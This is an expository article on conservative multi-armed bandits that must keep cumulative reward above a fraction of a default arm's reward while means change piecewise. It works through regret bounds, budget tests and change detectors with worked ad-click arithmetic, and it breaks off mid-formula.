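# Safe exploration in bandits with changing rewards: staying above a fraction of a default action's reward

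## The learning problem and the reward floor

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round a learner, usually a computer program, takes one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. Statisticians devised the model for clinical trials, where the actions are treatments, and engineers now also use it for recommender systems, radio channels and advertising. The learner has to explore, which means trying actions that may turn out badly in order to learn how good they are. In a conservative bandit, the learner must explore without letting its total reward fall too far below what a familiar default action would have earned. *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) combined that requirement with rewards that change without warning.

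Mukherjee uses the example of a start-up that earns money when visitors to its website click on ads. Suppose it has six ads and shows one to each visitor. A click gives a reward of 1, and no click gives 0. Each ad is an "arm", and the arm's mean reward is the share of visitors who would click on it. One ad is the default arm, or arm 0, which the company has run for years with tolerable results. The other K arms (here K = 5) are the alternatives. Each visitor is one round, and T is the number of rounds. The click rates below are far higher than any real ad's, to keep the arithmetic short.

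### Regret and the UCB rule

Regret is the usual measure of how well the learner does. When means stay fixed, it is T times the best arm's mean, minus the sum of the means of the arms the learner chose over T rounds. It can also be computed by multiplying the number of times the learner pulled each arm by that arm's optimality gap, which is the best arm's mean minus its own, and adding up the results. If the best ad has a mean of 0.6, showing an ad with a mean of 0.2 to 100 visitors adds 40 to the regret. A learner whose regret grows in proportion to T has failed to learn, since it loses as much per visitor at the end as at the start. Good algorithms keep regret on the order of √T or even log T.

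The learner does not know the means. It has the observed click rate of each ad, and around that rate it can build a confidence interval, a range that contains the true mean with a probability chosen in advance. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, consists of always choosing the arm whose interval reaches highest. In the version that Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, analyse, the score of an arm after n pulls is

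observed mean + √(2 ln T / n).

With T = 10,000, the added term is about 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.14 after 1,000. An ad with a click rate of 0.3 over 100 showings scores 0.73, and an ad with a click rate of 0.5 over 1,000 showings scores 0.64. The rule shows the next visitor the first ad, even though its click rate so far is lower. If that rate stays low, the ad's score drops as the interval narrows, and the rule returns to the other ad.

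### The floor and the budget

UCB experiments most at the beginning, when it knows least, and some organisations can't afford that. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that needs steady cash and cannot lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point in time. They turned the manager's worry into a constraint. Write Iₛ for the arm chosen in round s and X(s, i) for the reward that arm i pays in that round. Then

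Σₛ X(s, Iₛ) ≥ (1 − α) Σₛ X(s, 0) for every t from 1 to T, where both sums run over rounds s = 1 to t.

The risk parameter α is the share of the default arm's reward that the learner may lose. For Zonlex, α is 0.1. The right-hand side of the constraint is the floor. The budget is the left-hand side minus the floor, and the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative.

Suppose the default ad has a mean reward of 0.5, α = 0.1, and every reward equals its mean. The floor rises by 0.45 a round, so showing the default ad adds 0.05 to the budget. Showing an ad with a mean of 0.2 reduces the budget by 0.25, which takes five default pulls to offset. An ad with a mean of 0.47 is worse than the default but still adds 0.02, because only arms with means below (1 − α) times the default mean reduce the budget. Once the learner has found an ad with a mean of 0.6, each pull of it adds 0.15, so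 two pulls more than offset another trial of the 0.2 ad. The number of default pulls needed to offset that trial depends heavily on α. It is 1 at α = 0.3 and 59 at α = 0.01.

The learner can't do this sum exactly because the new ad's mean, 0.2, is unknown. It estimates the budget instead, valuing its pulls of the other arms at the lower ends of their confidence intervals. For an ad that hasn't been shown yet, the lower end is zero, so the learner must allow for a loss of the full 0.45 and needs nine default pulls before the first trial instead of five. If the default arm's mean is unknown too, as Mukherjee assumes, the learner calculates the floor from the upper end of that arm's interval. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, plays the UCB arm when the estimated budget allows it and the default arm otherwise. Much of the resulting caution comes from the estimation. In *Improved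 Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of the algorithm that could check the floor exactly, and its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB.

The constraint as written above concerns realised rewards, meaning the clicks that actually arrive. A company with bills to pay cares about these, but the constraint is hard to enforce. When the learner shows another ad, it never sees what the default would have earned, and even a good arm can earn little during a run of bad luck. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee the realised version with certainty. They assume that the default arm's reward is a known constant, or at least lies within a known range, and check before each trial that the total would still meet the constraint if the reward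 were zero. Their examples are a start-up in debt and an asset manager who has promised a return. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, also limit realised losses at every pull, measured against a known baseline mean. Any reward above the baseline refills the allowance for losses, whether it came from a good arm or from luck. However, their allowance is a fixed sum, while the floor here leaves room that grows with the default arm's earnings, and they aim to identify the best arm rather than to keep regret low.

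Wu and colleagues' main theorem uses mean rewards instead of realised ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user sets, the sum of the chosen arms' means must stay above (1 − α)t times the default arm's mean in every round t. This sum excludes luck with individual clicks, so the constraint can fail only if some confidence interval misses the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ.

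They also treat a weaker version that holds only in expectation, averaged over all possible runs. Suppose a learner tosses one coin at the start, then shows an ad with a mean of 0.9 forever on heads and an ad with a mean of 0.1 forever on tails. It averages 0.5 a round and satisfies this version, although half of all runs earn only about 0.1 a round, far below the floor. A learner that meets the high-probability version with a slightly smaller α also meets this one. With T = 10,000, δ = 1/T and a target α of 0.1, running with α of about 0.0999 is enough. The difference between the versions matters for reading Mukherjee, who writes the floor in realised rewards but computes the estimated budget from confidence intervals for means.

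All of these versions apply the floor in every round, which is much stricter than testing it only at the end. Suppose the learner shows the 0.2 ad to the first 1,000 of 10,000 visitors and the default ad to the rest. It finishes with about 4,700 clicks against a floor of 4,500, so it passes a final test. But after 1,000 visitors it had only 200 clicks against a floor of 450, and it did not reach the floor again until round 6,000. Zonlex would have run out of cash long before then. Garcelon and colleagues studied a manager who checks only every so many rounds, in a related model where the arms have known features. The learner can then explore between checks and recover in time for the next one, and the regret they could guarantee fell as the checks became less frequent. If a check can come in any round, the learner must meet the floor in every round. Worst-case theory shows only part of the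 difference between these rules, because Wu and colleagues' lower bound on regret already applies to a learner that must meet the floor only in the last round.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses an even stricter rule, which requires the expected reward in every round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Under this rule, the company could never show the 0.2 ad, however much surplus reward it had built up. The cumulative floor allows bad rounds as long as the surplus from earlier rounds covers the shortfall.

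### Rewards that change

Click rates change as visitors' tastes shift. The standard model for this is the piecewise-stationary bandit, also called piecewise i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). The arms' means stay constant for a stretch of rounds, called a segment, and then one or more of them jump. The round of the jump is a changepoint, and G is the number of changepoints up to round T. The size of an arm's jump is its changepoint gap. At a global changepoint every arm's mean changes, for example when a new kind of visitor arrives. At a local changepoint at least one arm's mean changes, but others may not. The default arm's mean can change too; in Mukherjee's model the default remains the same ad, but its click rate changes. Some papers count changepoints differently. For example, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary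 Bandits*, call the round a breakpoint and count a changepoint for each arm whose mean changes, so three breakpoints with six arms can produce 3 to 18 changepoints.

Regret needs a new benchmark once means move. Let ad A have a mean of 0.8 for the first 5,000 visitors and 0.2 for the next 5,000, and ad B the reverse. Either ad, shown throughout, earns about 5,000 clicks. Switching at the right moment earns 8,000. A learner that never leaves A has zero regret against the best single arm, and yet it has missed 3,000 clicks. Dynamic regret counts them. It is the sum over rounds of the currently best arm's mean minus the chosen arm's mean:

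Σₜ [μ*(t) − μ(Iₜ, t)].

Neither the dynamic benchmark nor the best single action suits every problem. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, give an example with one action whose mean is always 0.8 and another whose mean is 0 or 1, occasionally reset by a fair coin toss. If the coin is tossed every round, the learner can't predict the result and does best by always choosing the first action, which earns 0.8 a round. The dynamic benchmark still averages 0.9, so even a perfect learner has regret of 0.1 × T. If tosses are very rare, a good learner can track the second action's mean and earn close to 0.9 a round. The best single action earns 0.8 in the long run, so regret against it is negative, near −0.1 × T. Dynamic regret is a fair measure when segments last long enough for a learner to find the new best arm, which is the situation the piecewise-stationary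 model is meant for.

### How the demands collide

Mukherjee lists three things the learner must do at once: stay above the reward floor, adapt to changes in the rewards, and find the best arm quickly in each segment. These goals conflict.

Noticing a change takes exploration. If the learner has settled on the default ad at 0.5 and the 0.2 ad climbs to 0.9, nothing happens to the default ad's clicks. Only showing the other ad can reveal the rise. Checking it once every 100 rounds costs 0.3 in regret per check while nothing changes. After the rise, the learner waits about 50 rounds on average for its next look, losing 0.4 in each, and one click settles little because the ad drew some clicks before as well. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, worked out this trade-off for noiseless rewards and a single hidden improvement of known size g. With n other arms, and a policy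 allowed regret r when nothing changes, the smallest achievable worst-case regret under a change is of the order of

g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn),

capped at gT. Spending more on monitoring lowers the second term almost in proportion, until the first term dominates. Noise only adds to the bill. Algorithms for local changes therefore usually include forced exploration, scheduled pulls of arms that look inferior. Global changes are easier, because whichever arm the learner is playing changes too.

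Exploration uses up the budget. At α = 0.1, the learner can easily check five ads with means of 0.2 once every 100 rounds, because the checks use 1.25 of the budget and the 95 default pulls add 4.75. At α = 0.01, the same checks use 1.475 and the default pulls add less than 0.5. Each check then requires 59 default pulls, so the learner can check each of the five ads only once every 300 rounds. A strict floor therefore limits how soon the learner can notice that an arm has improved, at least until it finds one that earns more than the default.

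The budget calculation also relies on old observations. Mendelson and Tadmor use the term "belief inertia" for the way data from before a change keep an algorithm's estimates wrong afterwards. Suppose an arm has returned 0 in each of 200 pulls and then returns 1 every time. Its average reaches 0.5 only after 200 more pulls, and an algorithm that prefers another arm with an average of 0.5 will be slow to make them. Mendelson and Tadmor show that one changepoint is enough to make the regret of UCB grow in proportion to T. Their results are about regret, but the budget estimate uses the same outdated averages. Suppose α = 0.1 and the learner is showing an ad with a mean of 0.6 when the default ad's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The true floor now rises by 0.72 a round instead of 0.45. The learner estimates that it is gaining up to 0.15 a round, but it is losing 0.12. A true budget of 60 is gone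 after 500 rounds, while clicks on the ad it is showing look normal. Wide confidence intervals would absorb some of the error, but the intervals have narrowed as the old data accumulated.

The usual remedy for stale data is a change detector, which compares older observations with newer ones and discards the older ones after an alarm. Mukherjee's algorithms use one. Detectors need fresh pulls, but in the algorithm for local changes, the learner makes forced pulls to look for a change only while its estimated budget is not negative. An undetected change can make that estimate wrong.

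## Proofs for fixed rewards: what keeping the floor costs

The problem is much easier if the arms' means never change, because old observations still describe the current arms. The only remaining question is how much regret the floor adds. Wu and colleagues answered it for two algorithms, BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB, assuming at first that the learner knows the default arm's mean, μ₀.

### BudgetFirst

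BudgetFirst saves first and explores later. The learner plays the default arm for t₀ rounds, then switches to UCB for good. UCB's worst-case regret, R, is of the order √(KT) times a small logarithmic factor. After t rounds the learner has therefore earned at least tμ₀ − R, while the floor stands at (1 − α)tμ₀. Earnings are sure to cover the floor once αμ₀t reaches R, so the learner has to save for

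t₀ = R / (αμ₀)

rounds. Each of them costs Δ₀, the default arm's optimality gap. Unless Δ₀ is small, the floor multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 when α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. For a company with five alternative ads and 10,000 visitors, √(KT) is about 224. Even without the logarithmic factor, the first 4,470 visitors would see only the default ad. At α = 0.01 the saving phase would outlast the run.

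Much of this cost comes from the calculation and not from the method. As Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out, BudgetFirst saves enough to cover UCB's regret over all T rounds, and it doesn't need that much. Suppose UCB's regret after m rounds of exploration is at most √(Km). Regret is measured from the best arm, whose mean exceeds the floor's increase per round by Δ₀ + αμ₀. After m rounds, exploration has therefore used up at most

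√(Km) − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)m

of the budget. The square root dominates early and the linear term later, so the expression peaks at K / (4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), whatever T is. If the best ad has a mean of 0.6, the peak is about 8.3, after some 56 rounds of exploration, and 167 default pulls pay for it. The catch is that the learner must know Δ₀, and so must know how good the best ad is before trying it. It could play safe by assuming that Δ₀ is zero, but then it would need 500 default pulls.

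### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB needs no such guess, because the learner saves only when it has to. In each round t it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every alternative arm i, which is the observed mean plus or minus √(ψ/Nᵢ). Here Nᵢ is the number of pulls so far and ψ = 2 ln(KNᵢ³/δ). Means can't be negative, so it raises any negative lower end to zero. For the default arm, both ends equal μ₀.
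2. It finds the UCB arm, J.
3. It calculates the lowest budget that the intervals allow if it plays J now. With λᵢ for the lower end of arm i's interval, this is ξ = Σᵢ Nᵢλᵢ + λ_J − (1 − α)tμ₀, where the sum includes the default arm.
4. It plays J if ξ is at least zero, and the default arm otherwise.

The third step uses the current lower ends, so an ad's first few showings initially count as zero, then for more as the ad's interval narrows.

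If the learner doesn't know μ₀, it needs an interval for the default arm too. The default mean enters the budget twice, because it determines both the expected reward from default pulls and the floor. Wu and colleagues combine the two into a single term, (N₀ − (1 − α)t)θ₀, where θ₀ is the upper end of the default arm's interval. Suppose α = 0.1, 600 of 1,000 rounds went to the default ad, and its interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The combined term is (600 − 900) × 0.6 = −180. Bounding the earnings and the floor separately would give 600 × 0.4 − 900 × 0.6 = −300, which is needlessly low because a single mean can't be both 0.4 and 0.6. If N₀ exceeds (1 − α)t, the lower end becomes the cautious choice, but the default pulls then cover the floor on their own.

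### The theorem and its proof

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers the version with a known default mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the floor holds in every round and the regret is at most

Σᵢ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) Σᵢ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

L is the value of ψ after T pulls, so it grows like log T. The first sum runs over the alternatives that are worse than the best arm, and it is the usual cost of UCB. The other terms are the cost of default pulls, and the last sum runs over all K alternatives. In the worst case over all possible means, the bound is of the order

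√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The floor now adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the regret for a company with a million visitors, K = 5, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 would be about 2,240 with UCB alone, 2,340 with Conservative UCB and 44,700 with BudgetFirst as Wu and colleagues analysed it. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, apart from L. When the default mean is unknown, their Theorem 5 changes the 6 in the formula to a 7 and includes the default arm in the first sum.

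Wu and colleagues choose ψ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true mean in every round. When this holds, ξ is never higher than the true budget would be after playing J, so the learner explores only when the true budget would stay at or above zero. A default pull always adds αμ₀ to the true budget, so the budget never falls below zero and the floor holds in every round.

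The regret bound comes from counting how often the learner pulls each suboptimal arm. The upper end of the best arm's interval is at least its mean, μ*, so the learner pulls another arm i only if the upper end of that arm's interval is also at least μ*. That upper end is at most 2√(L/Nᵢ) above arm i's true mean, so 2√(L/Nᵢ) must be at least Δᵢ. The learner therefore pulls arm i at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times.

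The count of default pulls comes from the last round in which the learner fell back on the default arm. It did so because ξ was negative, and rearranging that inequality gives

αμ₀N₀ < 1 + Σᵢ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = Nᵢ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(LNᵢ)

and the pull counts are those just before that round. The left side is what the default pulls have added to the budget. Sᵢ is what alternative i appears to have taken out of it, which is its true shortfall against the floor plus a margin for uncertainty. If the arm's mean is below (1 − α)μ₀, the limit on its pulls keeps Sᵢ below 6L/Δᵢ + 2. If the mean is higher, the first part of Sᵢ is negative and Sᵢ behaves like the expression for BudgetFirst, rising with the square root and then falling. For the best arm it never exceeds L/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)). Adding these limits and dividing by αμ₀ bounds N₀, and because the learner makes no default pulls after that last round,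 the bound covers the whole run.

After 800 showings, an ad with a mean of 0.6 has actually added 120 to the budget. With K = 5 and δ = 1/10,000, the margin is 222, so the learner counts the ad as having removed 102 and needs about 2,000 default pulls to make up for this apparent loss. Wu and colleagues' intervals allow for noisier rewards than clicks. Intervals made for clicks would be half as wide, and fewer than 450 default pulls would be enough.

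The constants in the theorem are larger still. If the best ad has a mean of 0.6 and the other four alternatives have means of 0.2, the bound allows about 185,000 default pulls in a run of 10,000 rounds. The theorem helps show how losses change with α, K and T, but a company couldn't use it to forecast their size.

### Small α and a good default

In the worst-case formula, the floor term grows as α shrinks and eventually exceeds the UCB term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal at α = √(K/T)/μ₀, which is about 0.045 for five alternative ads and 10,000 visitors. At α = 0.1, the UCB term is larger, at 224 against 100 for the floor term. At α = 0.01, the floor term rises to 1,000. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the learner can never lose more than a fixed total, however long the run, and Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard".

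A small α adds much less regret when the default arm is nearly optimal. Each default pull then adds very little regret, so even a long saving phase adds little in total. Clearly bad alternatives also drop out after a few pulls and use up little of the budget. Wu and colleagues make this argument from the last sum in their theorem, where each term is small if Δ₀ is small and Δᵢ is large.

The formula as printed doesn't quite support them. The best arm has Δᵢ = 0, so its term in the sum is Δ₀/Δ₀ = 1 however good the default is, and the cost never falls below 6L/(αμ₀) unless the default arm is itself the best. But the proof contains a sharper figure, the limit of L/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) on what the best arm appears to take out. Multiplied by Δ₀ and divided by αμ₀, it gives a cost that vanishes with Δ₀. For α = 0.01 and μ₀ = 0.5, this cost is about 48L when Δ₀ = 0.1 and about 8L when Δ₀ = 0.001. Yang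 and colleagues prove a bound of this form for all the arms together, in which the default pulls cost about

KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

up to logarithmic factors. It holds even if the learner knows neither Δ₀ nor μ₀. When Δ₀ is much larger than αμ₀, this is Wu and colleagues' K/(αμ₀) again.

### Where the proof relies on fixed means

Every step above assumes that the intervals are valid in every round, but a single change in an arm's mean can make its interval invalid. Suppose the learner has shown an ad 1,000 times at a mean of 0.2, and the mean then jumps to 0.8. With the same K and δ as before, the upper end of the ad's interval is about 0.45, below the default ad's known mean of 0.5. The ad is now the best arm, but its interval lies below μ*, so the proof no longer limits how often the learner pulls the other arms. The interval's width depends only on the number of pulls, so the learner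 never shows the ad again, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds left.

The budget estimate is less sensitive to changes in the alternatives. An ad's number of pulls times its observed mean equals the clicks it has earned, even if its true mean changed along the way. Only the value of the next pull can be badly wrong, by at most one click. This works as long as the learner keeps counting the clicks it has already earned. A learner that discards observations after an alarm has to carry those clicks over as a fixed total, because valuing old pulls at a new lower end would misstate what they earned.

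A change in the default arm's reward causes a bigger problem. The expression (1 − α)tμ₀ uses a single mean for all t rounds, so if the default ad improves while the learner is showing another ad, the calculated floor is too low, and the gap between it and the true floor grows every round.

The count of default pulls also relies on each Δᵢ staying constant for the whole run. After a change, the learner may have to test every arm again, so each segment can require additional default pulls.

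### Later refinements

Later papers mostly kept the test-then-fall-back design and changed the reward model or the budget test. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, treat linear rewards. Each action comes with a list of d known features, and its mean is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A pull of one action then says something about the others. The learner keeps a set of plausible weights and explores only if the floor would hold under the worst of them. The default pulls cost an amount that doesn't grow with T, where Wu and colleagues' bound has a factor of log T. The improvement is smaller than it looks, since it assumes a fixed δ. With the usual choice of δ = 1/T, as Du and colleagues note, log T comes back. If the learner doesn't know the default's rewards, Kazerouni and colleagues' bound worsens from αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀) to (αμ₀)²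 in the denominator, a factor of 21 at α = 0.01, μ₀ = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 0.1. (Their printed theorems contain two slips. The bound on the number of default pulls omits a factor that its own proof produces, and Garcelon and colleagues point out a stray denominator in the regret bound.)

Garcelon and colleagues tried to reduce the excess caution. They take the total reward the learner has actually received from exploring and subtract one margin for luck, instead of valuing each arm's pulls at a lower end. This helps because separate margins add up. For five ads with 200 showings each, five margins proportional to √200 come to 71, while one margin for all 1,000 showings is 32. They also changed what happens when the UCB arm fails the test. The learner then plays the most promising arm that passes, and plays the default arm only if nothing more promising does. Wu and colleagues had suggested falling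 back on the arm with the highest lower end, and expected a constant-factor gain at most. Garcelon and colleagues couldn't prove a better regret bound than Kazerouni and colleagues', and their stated bound is formally weaker, with (αμ₀)² in the denominator, so the case for their changes is empirical.

Du and colleagues' algorithm, GenCB, can wrap any standard bandit algorithm, and lets it explore only if a reward of zero wouldn't take the total reward below the floor. If the standard algorithm has an expected regret of at most B(T), the wrapped version has at most B(T) + CΔ₀, where C doesn't depend on T. But C can be very large. If the standard algorithm is UCB, C grows with the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the suboptimal arms, so an ad with a mean of 0.599 contributes 1,000 to that sum when the best ad has a mean of 0.6. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the same ad contributes about 1 to the last sum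 if Δ₀ = 0.1, because that sum depends on the larger of Δᵢ and Δ₀ − Δᵢ. For a run of realistic length, a moderate multiple of log T can be a better guarantee than a very large constant.

GenCB's test uses no estimated means, so the floor holds even if the other arms' rewards change, as long as the default arm's reward stays at its known value. Wu and colleagues use the same test against adversarial rewards. The regret bound is not guaranteed when rewards change, because it relies on B(T), which UCB achieves only for fixed means.

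Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2024), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, drop the linearity assumption. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost must stay below (1 + α) times the default's. A regression method, such as a neural network trained as data arrive, predicts each arm's cost. The learner then picks an arm at random, favouring those with low predicted costs, and tests the pick against the limit. Confidence intervals are hard to obtain for such general models, so the test adds a margin to the predictions based on the regression method's guaranteed error. The loss from default pulls grows with that error, which adds a factor of log T for neural networks.

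The table lists the regret from default pulls in each bound. It omits most logarithmic factors and assumes the default's mean reward is the same in every round.

| Work | Rewards | Regret from default pulls | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | separate arms | K/(αμ₀) | log T |
| Yang and colleagues | separate arms | KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) | at most logarithmic |
| Du and colleagues | separate arms, floor on realised rewards | Δ₀Σ(1/Δᵢ)/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) | none |
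| Kazerouni and colleagues | linear in d features | d²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) | none for fixed δ |
| Garcelon and colleagues | linear in d features | d²Δ₀/(αμ₀)² | none for fixed δ |
| Deb and colleagues | neural network, costs | K/α | log T |

In the models with features, an action's mean reward can change from round to round as its features change. For example, an ad can do well with one visitor and badly with the next. But the rule that turns features into rewards stays fixed, so these proofs cover only changes in reward that come from changes in the features. If visitors' tastes shift in a way that the features don't reflect, these proofs fail in the same way as the proof for separate arms.

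### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers change the constraint. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents chooses one action per round, and that action's mean reward, averaged over the agents, must satisfy the stricter per-round rule. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the fractional floor with a requirement that the expected total loss against the default grow at most logarithmically.

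*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends the floor to a learner that shows users two items and sees only which one they prefer. Comparisons show differences in quality but not its overall level, so a lower bound on total quality may never become tight. Deb and colleagues show that using Kazerouni and colleagues' test unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to T. They instead score each item by its probability of beating the best one available, and apply the floor to the better item of each pair. Any pair that contains the default item is then safe, so the learner can still learn by pairing the default with an item it is unsure about. For linear models, the floor again adds regret that doesn't grow with T, this time proportional to 1/α².

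*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) is the work closest to Wu and colleagues' original problem. Cheng studies linear rewards with an unknown default mean, and bounds the difference between an action's reward and the floor directly instead of bounding each separately. This extends the idea behind Wu and colleagues' combined term to actions that share features. In simulations with α = 0.05 and varied past data, the learner fell back on the default in 88% of rounds with separate bounds and in 19% with the direct bound. When it also revalued all its past choices together using new data, the figure fell to 0.5%. When the past data came only from the default, the direct bound reduced fallback only from 94% to 92%, and adding revaluation reduced it to 12%. Revaluation works because the same weights generated the old and new rewards,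 and Cheng notes that the study does not establish robustness to drifting weights.

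## Proofs for changing rewards without a floor: detect and restart

A single change in the rewards can invalidate the confidence intervals used in the proofs for fixed rewards. Researchers have mostly studied changing rewards without a floor, where the learner may lose any amount in any round and is judged only by its dynamic regret. The default arm is then treated like every other arm, and the bounds use the total number of arms, A. For the company with one default ad and five alternatives, A is 6.

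### Forgetting gradually

One remedy is to give old observations less weight or drop them. Discounted UCB multiplies each past reward by a number slightly below 1 for every round since then. Sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent rounds. Both then apply the UCB rule to what remains. For 10,000 visitors and four changes, the settings that Besson and colleagues quote give discounted UCB a discount factor of 0.995, which halves a click's weight after about 138 rounds, and give sliding-window UCB a window of about 300 rounds.

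These algorithms don't need to detect changes, but they lose useful evidence when nothing changes. A window of 300 rounds holds about 50 observations per ad if the learner divides them equally, and the learner has to keep retesting bad ads because old observations drop out of the window. Besson and colleagues give a regret bound of order A√(GT) ln T for both algorithms, but the user has to know T and G in advance to get it, because the best discount factor and window length depend on them.

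Detect-and-restart algorithms keep all their data until an alarm, so they can learn almost as well as ordinary UCB during a long segment without changes. Their performance then depends on how quickly the detector raises an alarm after the rewards change.

### Two detectors

Mukherjee and Maillard (2019), in *Distribution-dependent and Time-uniform Bounds for Piecewise i.i.d Bandits*, used a confidence scan. It works on one arm at a time:

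1. List the arm's rewards since the last restart, in order.
2. Split the list into an older and a newer part, at every possible point.
3. For each split, compute a confidence interval for the mean of each part.
4. Raise an alarm if the two intervals fail to overlap for any split.

Suppose each interval extends 3.68/√N on either side of the average of N rewards, which is about what Mukherjee and Maillard's formula gives for 10,000 rounds and an error probability of 1 in 10,000. An ad's mean reward rises by 0.4 after 1,000 pulls. We ignore noise, so each average equals the true mean. The older interval extends 3.68/√1,000 = 0.116 from its centre. For the two intervals not to overlap, the newer one can extend at most 0.4 − 0.116 = 0.284, which takes (3.68/0.284)², or about 170, pulls of that ad after the change. If the learner shows the ad to one visitor in 100, the alarm comes about 17,000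 visitors after the change.

The scan also needs enough data from before the change. If the same ad's mean had risen by 0.1, no number of later pulls would trigger an alarm, because the older interval alone extends more than 0.1. An alarm would have required more than 1,350 pulls of the ad before the change.

The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR test, compares two explanations of the same list. In one, a single mean produced all the rewards. In the other, the mean changed at some point. For each explanation, the learner finds the means that make the observed rewards most probable, and it raises an alarm if the two-mean explanation fits much better. For clicks, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with a split after s of n rewards, is

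s · kl(older average, overall average) + (n − s) · kl(newer average, overall average),

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how badly a mean of y fits an observed click rate of x. The test takes the largest value over all splits and compares it with a threshold. If the averages of the two parts are equal, both terms are zero.

A simpler version of the test replaces kl(x, y) with 2(x − y)². With r rewards after the split, it raises an alarm when the averages differ by at least c√(1/s + 1/r), where c depends on the threshold. The confidence scan adds two separate margins, so it requires a larger difference, more than c(1/√s + 1/√r). With c = 3.68, the example takes 93 pulls with the GLR test and about 170 with the confidence scan.

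The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of test. Besson and colleagues prove that their test for clicks has a false-alarm probability of at most δ at one threshold, but they call that threshold "a bit conservative" and recommend a lower one in practice. For an ad whose click rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after 1,000 pulls, with δ = 1/10,000, the proven threshold is almost three times the recommended one, and detection takes about 180 pulls instead of 56. Simulations that use the lower threshold therefore test a considerably faster detector than the one in the theorem.

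### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but makes false alarms more likely. Reducing the false alarm probability δ adds fairly little delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the last example, reducing δ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million raises the number of pulls from 56 to 84. Smaller shifts add much more delay. With the simpler GLR test and c = 3.68, halving the shift from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the number of pulls from 93 to 512.

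After a false alarm, the learner has to relearn arms it had already learned, and after a missed change, it may keep playing the wrong arm. One of Besson and colleagues' simulations shows how much these errors can differ in their effect on regret. The simulation had three arms, 100,000 rounds and four breakpoints at which every mean changed. CUSUM-UCB, which restarts one arm at a time, raised 38.5 alarms on average with a sensitive setting, although 12 would have covered every change, and its regret was 1,270. M-UCB, which compares the two halves of an arm's most recent pulls, raised no alarms with a window of 200 pulls, and its regret was 9,674. A version of UCB that ignored changes had a regret of 2,425.

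### Forced exploration and the square root of G

Within a segment, UCB pulls a seemingly bad arm only about log T times, which is too few for a detector to detect a change in that arm. If only some arms change, the learner has to schedule extra pulls, and how often it does so largely determines the form of the regret bound.

Suppose a share p of all rounds goes to forced pulls, divided equally among the A arms. Each arm then gets one every A/p rounds. A detector that needs n pulls raises its alarm about nA/p rounds after the change. If every forced pull and every round of delay costs at most 1, the total cost is at most

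pT + GnA/p.

This is smallest at p = √(GnA/T), where it equals 2√(GnAT), so regret grows with the square root of G. But choosing this p requires knowing G. Setting p = √(nA/T), the best choice for one change, makes the total (1 + G)√(nAT), which grows linearly with G. With a million visitors, six ads, n = 170 and 25 changes, the first formula gives about 319,000 and the second about 830,000. Exp3.R, an older algorithm, doesn't require G as an input, but its bound, GA√(T ln T), also grows linearly with G.

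GLR-klUCB, Besson and colleagues' algorithm, gets around this by adjusting p as it goes. It combines the GLR test with klUCB, a version of UCB with tighter intervals for clicks. After k − 1 alarms, the share of forced pulls is

p = √(kA ln T / T).

With six ads and a million visitors, p is about 0.9% at first and 2% after four alarms. It depends on the number of alarms so far, which is used in place of the unknown G. Delays are long early in the run and get shorter as alarms accumulate. The total delay is proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√G, which is less than 2√G, so the regret again grows with √G.

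The schedule doesn't depend on the size of the changes, which the learner doesn't know either. A price for that appears in the regret bound, which is of order

√(GAT ln T) / Δ²,

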